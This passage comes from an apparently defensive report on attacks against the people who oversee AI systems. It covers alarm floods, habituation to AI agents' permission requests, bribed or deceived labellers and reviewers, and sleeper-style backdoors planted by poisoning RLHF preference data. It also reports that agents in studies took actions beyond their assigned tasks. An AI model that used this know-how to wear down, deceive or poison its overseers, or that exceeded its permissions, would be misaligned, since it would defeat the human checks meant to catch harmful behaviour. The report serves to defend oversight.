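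Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They cite a 2010 press report of a patient's death to show the consequences. The patient's monitor sounded repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* links false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% to nurses ignoring alarms or wrongly switching them off. This is strong evidence that fatigue occurs, but a defender cannot use it to estimate how much attention falls with each extra false alarm.

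*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment suggesting that the effect can carry over from one set of alarms to the next. Dutt and colleagues trained one group on simulated security alarms of which 52% were true, and another on alarms of which 12% were true. Both groups then judged the same new set, in which 32% were true. The group trained on more true alarms caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms of its own. If reviewers learn in the same way, a flood of false alarms could impair their judgement for some time after it ends.

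### Rare targets

The prevalence effect appears even in searches where no machine raises an alarm, so it doesn't depend on distrust of a machine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

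How often each type of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the worked example, a category with one true flag a day makes up about 0.5% of flags on an ordinary day and 0.1% under attack. The game's percentages don't apply to reviewing posts, which is a different task from searching X-ray images, but the flood makes each category of harm rarer among the flags, closer to the frequencies at which players missed the most.

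Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested whether email attacks are more likely to succeed when they are rare. Participants worked through 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were malicious. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Each participant at the 1% rate saw only about three attacks, so their individual scores are rough.

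Sawyer and Hancock describe a paradox in which a better filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, and people then miss a larger share of them. The filter is usually still worth having. When targets became 50 times rarer in the baggage task, the miss rate rose fourfold, but the total number of missed targets still fell by more than 90%. Flooding is different because it makes harmful posts a smaller share of the queue without reducing their number.

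Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays and asked after a quarter of the displays whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The researchers assigned people to rare or common targets but only measured mind wandering, so the evidence that it causes the misses is weaker than the evidence for the prevalence effect itself.

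### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write code or run errands often ask a person to approve an action before taking it. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, lists overwhelming that person among the threats to such agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

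Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because most requests should be approved. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges every request correctly approves 99.9% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they do push back sometimes. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, since they may just prefer another approach.

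A better test is how often people approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

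Habituation would produce that decline, but the comparison is between different testers, and part of the decline may reflect who had long sessions. The 17% is more striking because it means that most testers approved the command before they had much time to tire. They worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the results to support a product change that removes most of these requests.

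*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people without a software background were more discerning. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.8, so they were clearly reading the requests. Some approvals of excessive actions may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they had not asked for it.

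Yan also tested whether fewer requests would help. A second group set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will examine each request more carefully if they get fewer.

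Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible if people can recognise them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

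That paper examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample contains only incidents, it cannot show how often approval goes wrong, but it does show that many users respond to constant requests by turning them off.

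Code review is slower and more deliberate than clicking on a permission request, but reviewers also come to approve more and comment less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the change.

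The agents' code may have improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they think may reflect a growing backlog. Overload, habituation or well-founded trust could therefore explain their data. To tell these apart, a project would need to count the defects that reviewers let through.

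### Floods in practice

The clearest case of intended overload targeted journalists rather than people overseeing an AI-enabled system. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, published in June 2024, describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organisations, asking them to check dubious claims. The senders had fabricated the graffiti, videos and screenshots they wanted checked. CheckFirst concluded that the senders wanted to divert journalists' resources, and perhaps to spread the claims through published debunkings.

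In its third report, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 falsified items since September 2024 and described the campaign as fuelled by AI. AI helped the attacker produce material, but the targets were doing ordinary fact-checking, so the case is only an analogy for an attack on a moderation queue.

Those counts show the senders' effort but not how much time journalists lost. A few emails a day would not overload a classifier, but each could take up hours of a fact-checker's time. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the campaign continued but had much less effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe once they knew about it and had improved their digital security. People who recognise a campaign can dismiss its next message quickly, which saves most of the time they would have spent checking it.

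Coordinated false reporting is closer to the moderation example. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against critics of the government. They wanted Meta to silence those critics, so any overload of its reviewers was a side effect. Meta's account does not show that AI made the wrongful decisions. The case does show that attackers can file complaints in bulk, and that defenders have to consider wrongful removals as well as missed posts.

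The 2022 breach of Uber resembles the problem of permission requests, although it involved no AI. An attacker who had a contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. Uber said the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker reportedly also posed as Uber's IT staff, so deception may have mattered as much as repetition. Every request was a true sign of an attack, because the contractor was not trying to log in. A high positive predictive value (PPV) does not protect people if requests are easy to accept and keep coming.

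False terrain warnings in aircraft are an accidental case, and also involve no AI. Airliners carry a system that compares their position with a map of the ground and warns pilots of a possible collision. Interference with satellite navigation near conflict zones has given some aircraft false positions, which triggered urgent warnings at safe altitudes. Much of this interference is aimed at drones and missiles, but it can teach airline crews to doubt the warning or to switch it off. An attacker who can falsify an alarm system's inputs could therefore discredit its alarms without changing the system itself. (Suppressing true alarms is a different attack, which belongs with falsifying what people are shown.)

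### Limits, groups and priorities

The simplest defence against a flood is to limit how much each source can send. If the moderation service limited each account to 20 reports a day, an attacker would need 40 accounts to report 800 posts in a day. That raises the attacker's costs, though not by much if accounts are cheap. A single limit shared by all accounts would be worse than none. If the service accepted only the first 300 reports each day, an attacker could submit all 300 and the service would reject genuine reports.

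Limiting the share of reviewers' time that a source can take is safer. Suppose the service recognises that the 800 false flags come from related accounts and allots them 30 checks a day. Reviewers then have 270 checks for the other 209 flags, so they again see all 9 true ones. The service should delay the remaining flags from the related accounts rather than discard them, because some may be genuine.

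Grouping duplicates can save even more work. If the 800 flags concern near-copies of 20 posts, reviewers can make 20 decisions instead of 800, and the whole queue fits within their day. But one wrong decision affects every post in the group. An attacker could try to get a harmless version cleared and then post a harmful one that the software treats as a copy. The service can reduce this risk by requiring a closer match to clear a post automatically than to group it, and by having reviewers open a few random posts in each group.

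When reviewers cannot check every flag, a priority rule decides which ones they see, and a bad rule can find fewer true flags than random selection. Suppose reviewers start with the posts that have the most user reports, and the attacker gives each of the attacker's 800 harmless posts five reports. If the 9 true flags have fewer reports, reviewers spend all 300 checks on the attacker's posts and see none of the 9. Random selection would have shown them 2.7 on average. Reserving 100 of the 300 checks for a random sample of the remaining flags would let them see about 1.1 on average.

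Risk-based sampling avoids some of this by giving more checks to posts that would do the most harm, while still giving every flag some chance of being checked. However, it works only as well as its estimate of risk. *Cutting the Fuse* notes that tools for ranking security alerts often rely on how unusual an event is, and work poorly against attackers who look normal because they use a system's legitimate commands. A moderation service has the same problem with any signal that users can easily produce, including views and reports.

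Defenders also respond to false alarms by writing exceptions that silence them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rules. An attacker who causes enough false alarms of one kind may therefore create a lasting blind spot. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date would at least force someone to reconsider it.

For permission requests, the equivalent remedy is to stop asking about harmless actions. Anthropic now uses a classifier that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 excessive actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Many login services now ask the user to type a number shown on the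 login screen. Someone who isn't logging in cannot see that number, so tapping "approve" out of fatigue no longer grants access.

### Alarm-rate standards

Refineries and power stations dealt with alarm floods long before AI, and their engineers developed numerical targets. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. The guide sets a benchmark of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes per operator in normal operation, and describes more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, an operator should get no more than about ten alarms.

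By that benchmark, the intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied were overloaded on an average day. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or one every 7.7 minutes, so a nurse with two patients would have had one every 3.9 minutes.

The benchmark numbers do not transfer to content reviewers, because a plant operator has other work to do between alarms, while reviewing flags is a reviewer's whole job. Three reviewers who share 300 flags over an eight-hour shift each get one about every five minutes, which would exceed the benchmark but may be comfortable. The practice of measuring each person's load, both in the worst ten minutes and as a daily average, does transfer, as does treating an excess as a fault in the system. A moderation service could set its own limit by finding the rate at which its reviewers begin to make more mistakes.

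A supervisor who has to meet a target for the number of alarms may also be tempted to raise the classifier's threshold during an attack, which reduces alarms but causes the classifier to miss more harmful posts. A defender should therefore track missed posts alongside the alarm rate.

### Planted test cases

Airport screening offers a possible remedy for the prevalence effect. Many countries require software that adds fictitious weapons to some X-ray images of bags and immediately tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results are too low receive more training. Airports use the method mainly for training and monitoring, but it also makes weapons seem less rare.

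In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted test displays help people find rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Students found a larger share of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays or inserted a short block of test displays halfway through. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The scattered planted displays all contained a target, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a later experiment, the researchers found that planted displays helped because they made targets seem more common, not because students got feedback after each one.

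The planted cases helped more when they resembled the real targets. When people had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often among the planted cases. Eye tracking showed that the planted cases directed people's attention towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Planted posts that incite violence may therefore help reviewers find more of the same, but do little to help them spot a new kind of fraud. An attacker has good reason to choose something unlike the planted posts, so the service should keep updating those posts based on what reviewers recently missed.

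Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. But a second reader takes far more time, which a service with a backlog can't easily spare.

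Planting cases takes little review capacity by comparison. In the worked example under attack, reviewers find 2.7 true flags among the 300 they check. If 10 of the 300 were planted harmful posts, reviewers would have 290 checks left for real flags and would see 2.6 of the 9 true ones instead of 2.7. About 4.2% of what they see would be harmful, close to the ordinary 4.3%. The service would have to measure whether reviewers' attention recovered as well.

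Planted posts would also help with that measurement, because the supervisor knows the right answer to each one. Ten a day, spread evenly around the clock, would give about 12 for each hour of the day over a month. That is enough to reveal a bad hour like the one in the earlier night-shift example, when reviewers would miss about seven planted posts, compared with one in each of the other hours. Some planted posts should enter at the back of the queue instead of going straight to a reviewer's screen. If nobody opens them, the service has too many flags for its staff. If reviewers open and clear them, the cause is more likely to be fatigue, rarity or poor information, and a shorter queue alone may not fix it.

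## Deceiving, bribing and infiltrating labellers and content reviewers

The attacks described so far exploit honest people's mistakes. An attacker can also approach labellers and reviewers directly with a false story, money or threats, or place an accomplice among them. Planted test cases can expose a tired reviewer but may miss a bribed one, who can judge every test correctly and still approve the few posts the attacker cares about.

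### How a post becomes training data

Suppose the moderation service needs labels for 10,000 posts. An outside contractor recruits labellers and gives each an account. Software assigns each post to three labellers, who see the post, a short version of the rules and a question, such as whether the post incites violence. Some posts are hidden check questions with known answers, which the software uses to give each labeller a trust score. The software keeps the majority's answer for each post. Engineers filter the results, retrain the classifier on them and test it on other labelled posts. If the same labellers also produced the test labels, the test may not reveal their errors.

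An attacker can interfere at several points in this process:

| Route | Where it enters | What the defender might see |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The post itself, or a message to the labeller | Several honest labellers make the same mistake |
| Bribery or coercion | One labeller's answers | Errors on one topic and good work elsewhere |
| Sold or rented account | After recruitment, when someone else starts using the account | A sudden change in speed, accuracy or working hours, or several accounts that behave alike |
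| Hostile recruit | Recruitment | Possibly nothing until the target posts arrive |

Deception can work even when every labeller does the job well. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, studied image generators trained on people's choices between two pictures. They made pictures that looked ordinary and matched their descriptions, but that the model represented internally as something else. A labeller who reasonably preferred such a picture would unknowingly teach the model a harmful association. The researchers report success rates of up to 96.9%. This version of the attack requires detailed knowledge of part of the victim's system and access to the labelling process. The researchers call that access a premise and "not a verifiable fact".

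### Majority votes and captured labellers

Suppose each labeller is wrong about 5% of posts, and their errors are independent. The majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

*3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%*

If the attacker controls one of the three and that person always answers wrongly on the target posts, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two errs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the attacker controls two, the majority is always wrong on those posts.

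Random assignment makes it hard to get two captured labellers onto the same post. Suppose the attacker controls 10% of a large pool. A randomly chosen labeller then answers a target post wrongly with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and the majority is wrong with probability

*3 × 0.145² × 0.855 + 0.145³ ≈ 5.7%*

About half of the 5.7% comes from the 2.8% of posts that happen to go to two or three captured labellers. The attacker would have to capture 100 people in a pool of 1,000 to reach that share. If labellers could choose their own posts, two captured labellers could decide every target post they both picked. Using five labellers per post instead of three would lower the 5.7% to 2.4% but take two-thirds more work.

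Random assignment helps much less in a small pool. If the service has only six labellers for a language and the attacker controls two of them, the majority is wrong on 26% of target posts. A defender should therefore count the labellers who could receive a given kind of post, rather than the whole workforce.

The calculation also assumes that honest labellers err independently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, fatigue and interface design among the things that affect people's judgements, and labellers on the same project often share all three. An attacker can also write posts that mislead everyone in the same way. If a coded phrase fools each labeller 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single labeller. Adding more votes can't fix this, but including a labeller who knows the phrase might.

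### Outsourcing, pay and context

There is no publicly known case of an attacker bribing labellers to corrupt an AI model's training data. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because such corruption would be hard to detect and affected companies would have little reason to publicise it. The known cases involve other kinds of staff, so they are only analogies.

The most detailed recent case concerns customer support. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' data. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals wanted the data to deceive customers. The company refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information. Fortune (2025) reported that the breach could cost the company between $180 million and $400 million.

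Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. A legal complaint described in a later Fortune article alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of a customer's account, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. More than 69,000 customers were affected. When customers first sued in May, TaskUs told Fortune that it believed their claims had no merit.

Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, notes that the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. If that figure and the complaint are both right, a single picture was worth more than two weeks' pay. Low pay reduces the bribe an attacker has to offer, though it doesn't show that someone is dishonest.

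Better-paid staff also take bribes. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter, looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government for a Saudi official. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, he received two payments of $100,000 and a watch that he later valued at $42,000. The two cases suggest that higher pay would make some staff too expensive for ordinary criminals to bribe, but not for a government.

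Outsourcing adds a different weakness because the client sees little of what happens inside the contractor. If the allegations about team leaders are true, an honest agent who reported a bribe to a manager might have been telling someone involved in the scheme. A contractor that serves many clients is also an attractive target. A person familiar with the Coinbase incident told Fortune that the hackers had approached other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

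Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that, in the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase had caught and dismissed agents who were collecting information they did not need. It concluded only after the demand that they had all been part of one campaign. A moderation service that dismisses a reviewer for suspicious decisions should therefore check whether other reviewers, including those who work for other contractors, made similar decisions on the same subject.

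A labeller who sees only one post without the surrounding thread is easier to deceive, because a threat can look like a joke. But a labeller who doesn't know which client or model the work is for is harder to recruit for a specific purpose. The service can show labellers more of the thread without telling them who else will judge the post or how engineers will use the label.

### Cases at technology companies

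*Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of New York's financial regulator on a July 2020 attack on Twitter. The attackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. Four employees typed their login details into a fake website, and when the attackers entered those details on the real one, some employees also approved the resulting login requests. The attackers used the accounts of politicians, celebrities and companies to advertise a fraudulent offer, and stole over $118,000 in bitcoin.

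SecurityWeek reports that the attackers targeted about 130 accounts. They had reached internal tools that could transfer an account to a new owner, and they sold access to some accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Extradited and Pleads Guilty to Cyber Crime Offenses*. The regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and no chief information security officer at the time. Reviewers and supervisors in a moderation service use similar tools, although the Twitter employees were not overseeing an AI model. An attacker with a supervisor's login could raise the classifier's threshold without deceiving any reviewers.

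A reported case at Meta is closer to bribed moderation. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over users' accounts, and that some had allegedly accepted bribes worth thousands of dollars. They had misused an internal system for restoring access to accounts, so the alleged bribes were for an action as well as information.

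To coerce reviewers, an attacker must know who they are. The Guardian reported in June 2017 that a software fault at Facebook had exposed moderators' personal profiles to people whose groups they had removed, including suspected terrorists. The fault affected more than 1,000 workers. One moderator left Ireland and went into hiding after learning that people linked to a suspected terrorist group had viewed his profile. The article did not show that anyone used the information to change a moderation decision.

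In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had left project documents open to anyone with the link. Some listed labellers' private email addresses and whether the company suspected them of cheating. An attacker could use this information to choose whom to approach, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The best-known evidence about false recruits comes from remote IT work. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans and get jobs at more than 300 companies. The workers' main purpose was to earn money for the North Korean government, but the case shows that people using false identities can pass many employers' hiring checks. Labelling platforms that recruit online and never meet their workers may find such recruits even harder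 to detect.

### How much corrupted data changes a model

Developers of language models often ask labellers which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the choices directly.

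In an early experiment, the reward model was much easier to corrupt than the finished language model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious labeller who preferred harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or about 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even when 10% of the data was corrupted, so a routine test would have missed the attack.

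The attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the data, or more than 2,000 conversations, to make the finished language model respond to the secret word. A smaller share was enough if the attack concerned one narrow topic or the developers trained for longer. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise notes the difficulty, since preference labels affect the final model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

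Later research lowered the estimates of how much an attacker must corrupt. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of preference labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies a labeller who can reverse choices but cannot alter the prompts or answers. When a reward model relies on relatively few features, many different sets of reversals can produce the same model, so the attacker can look for the smallest set. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the size of that set and shows that existing attacks used more reversals than they needed.

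These savings assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset and choose which labels to reverse. A few bribed labellers who receive posts at random can do neither, so random assignment makes this attack harder as well as protecting the majority vote.

Ordinary users can also corrupt preference data if a developer trains on their votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of genuine and malicious feedback. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 genuine ones, the model chose a false financial claim in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% without the attack. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. If this holds more widely, a developer can't dilute an attack by collecting more genuine feedback.

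The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In one preliminary test, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time, even though half of the 10,000 training examples were malicious. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after an attack in which 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious. The training method also mattered. With a second common method, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal in 11% of multiple-choice tests, compared with as many as 65% under the first. Hillel and colleagues describe the two results as comparable, but the difference is large.

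Some training no longer uses human preferences and instead rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training has no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. No program can confirm whether a post is a threat or a joke, so moderation will probably continue to depend on human labels. But these studies did not test moderation classifiers, and a defender can't use 0.3% or 5% as a safe limit.

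### What AI adds to deception

Attackers now have AI systems that are better at persuading people than most humans are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI shifted people's political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

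The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly didn't notice the inaccuracies. A reviewer who asks a supposed colleague for more detail could therefore find the answer more convincing, even if it is invented.

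These effects fade. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving. The fading doesn't matter to an attacker who needs a reviewer to clear one post, but an attacker who wants a labeller to give biased answers for months would need to stay in contact.

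Covert persuasion is harder than open persuasion because the subject has to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of the covert group.

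A labeller who uses an AI assistant at work would not have that protection, because the subject comes up in every task. A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations relative to people who got a balanced account, about five times the main covert effect. Some of the shift remained three weeks later. An attacker who tampered with an assistant shared by all three labellers could also make their errors less independent.

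Neither study asked anyone to break a rule at work. A small donation to a well-known charity is an easy request, and changing an opinion about economic policy is very different from accepting a bribe. The callers who deceived Twitter's staff had to pass as IT workers, which takes inside knowledge and a plausible reason for calling as well as argument. AI's clearest contribution to social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or a decision) is probably that it can hold many fluent, detailed conversations at once at little cost.

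### Checking labels and decisions

Hidden check questions catch careless labellers, but a bribed labeller may answer honestly on every subject except one and keep a high trust score if no check question covers that subject. Ten check questions that closely resemble the target posts would expose a labeller who always answers them wrongly, since an honest labeller with a 5% error rate would usually get at most one wrong. The service therefore needs check questions for each type of serious harm, including rare ones. Check questions do not help against the pictures that Duan and colleagues made, because an honest labeller answers them correctly.

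Software can also look for labellers who disagree with the majority. Suppose a bribed labeller judges 2,000 posts, including 20 target posts. With the error rates used above, an honest labeller would disagree with the majority on about 95 of the 2,000 and the bribed one on about 112, a difference too small to stand out. But on the 20 target posts, the bribed labeller would disagree about 18 times and an honest one about once. The defender has to compare labellers by subject to see this.

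If two of the three labellers judging a post have been bribed, they can outvote the honest one, and a trust score based on agreement would count against that person. To detect collusion, the service should look for pairs of accounts that give the same unusual answers, and have an expert judge a random sample of posts without seeing the earlier votes. Matching answers don't prove collusion, because two people who know the same dialect may both notice something that other labellers miss.

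Separation of duties means no one can complete a sensitive action alone. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and chose the better answer. They suggest that having different people do these jobs would make the data more robust. In the moderation service, clearing a post could require two randomly chosen reviewers to agree. If the attacker controls 10% of reviewers and the rest wrongly clear 5% of harmful posts, the chance that both clear a target post is 2.1%, compared with 14.5% for one reviewer. Requiring two reviewers doubles the work, so a service with a backlog might do it only for posts that could lead to violence. Changes to the classifier's threshold are rare enough that the service could always require a second person's approval.

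### Protecting labellers and reviewers

The service can keep reviewers' names and personal accounts out of any system that users can see, so that a fault like Facebook's exposes less. The employer still has to know who is using each account, because sold accounts and false recruits are otherwise harder to detect. It can check people's identities when it hires them and again when an account's working pattern suddenly changes. Frequent checks can be intrusive, and the records they create also need protection.

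Anyone who is offered a bribe or threatened needs to be able to report it outside their own team, and preferably outside the contractor. They also need to know that they won't lose their job for reporting it. Otherwise, a labeller who made one bad decision under threat may hide it, which gives the attacker something else to threaten them with.

Higher pay, secure contracts and manageable quotas make a bribe less tempting and give people more to lose by taking one. They also reduce honest errors, which matter because a captured labeller often needs another labeller to make a mistake before the majority label is wrong. If three people label each post and one is captured, cutting the honest labellers' error rate from 5% to 2% would reduce the share of target posts with a wrong majority from 9.75% to about 4%. There are other strong reasons to improve conditions, but there is little direct evidence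 of how much this reduces bribery. Better conditions can't be expected to stop someone who took the job to sabotage it, since that person lacks the intention to do the job properly, on which oversight depends.

### Training staff to recognise deception

After the Twitter breach, Cooley concluded that it was critical to train people regularly to identify phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. But in a large trial at UC San Diego Health, presented in 2025, such training achieved very little.

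*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) describes ten simulated phishing campaigns that a hospital system sent to over 19,500 employees during eight months of 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Employees who clicked a simulated phishing link immediately saw their assigned training, or an error page if they were in the control group. UC San Diego describes the trial as the largest study of anti-phishing training to date.

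Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The content of the message mattered far more, with some messages fooling 1–2% of recipients and others around 30%. Over the whole trial, more than half of employees clicked at least one link. Clicking showed no relationship to how recently an employee had completed the annual security course, though employees had not been randomly assigned to course dates.

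More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but people who finish an exercise may already have been more careful. People who completed more of the static pages were more likely to click later. Ho and colleagues also cite a separate 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees, in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones.

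The trial tested the usual forms of training against email links, and it is strong evidence against making such training the main defence. A short briefing for a few supervisors who control powerful tools, or practice in handling a suspicious phone call, may still be worthwhile, since the trial tested neither. Some technical measures work even when an employee believes the attacker. For example, a physical security key responds only to the genuine website, so an employee who reaches a fake login page cannot use the key to let the attacker in, though it does not stop an employee who has agreed to help.

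## Manipulating what people are shown

Overseers rarely observe directly what they are judging. A plant operator reads pressure figures on a screen, and a content reviewer reads a copy of a post that software has fetched from a database. An attacker who can falsify this information can cause even an honest, well-rested overseer to make the wrong decision.

### Normal readings during an attack

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that did not involve AI. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) worked out from Stuxnet's code how it would have deceived the plant's operators.

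An early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then fed them to the plant's control program in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The control-room screens would have shown normal pressure throughout, and the automatic alarms, which used the same readings, would have stayed silent. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the software also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so the separate devices that should have released excess gas would have treated any pressure as normal.

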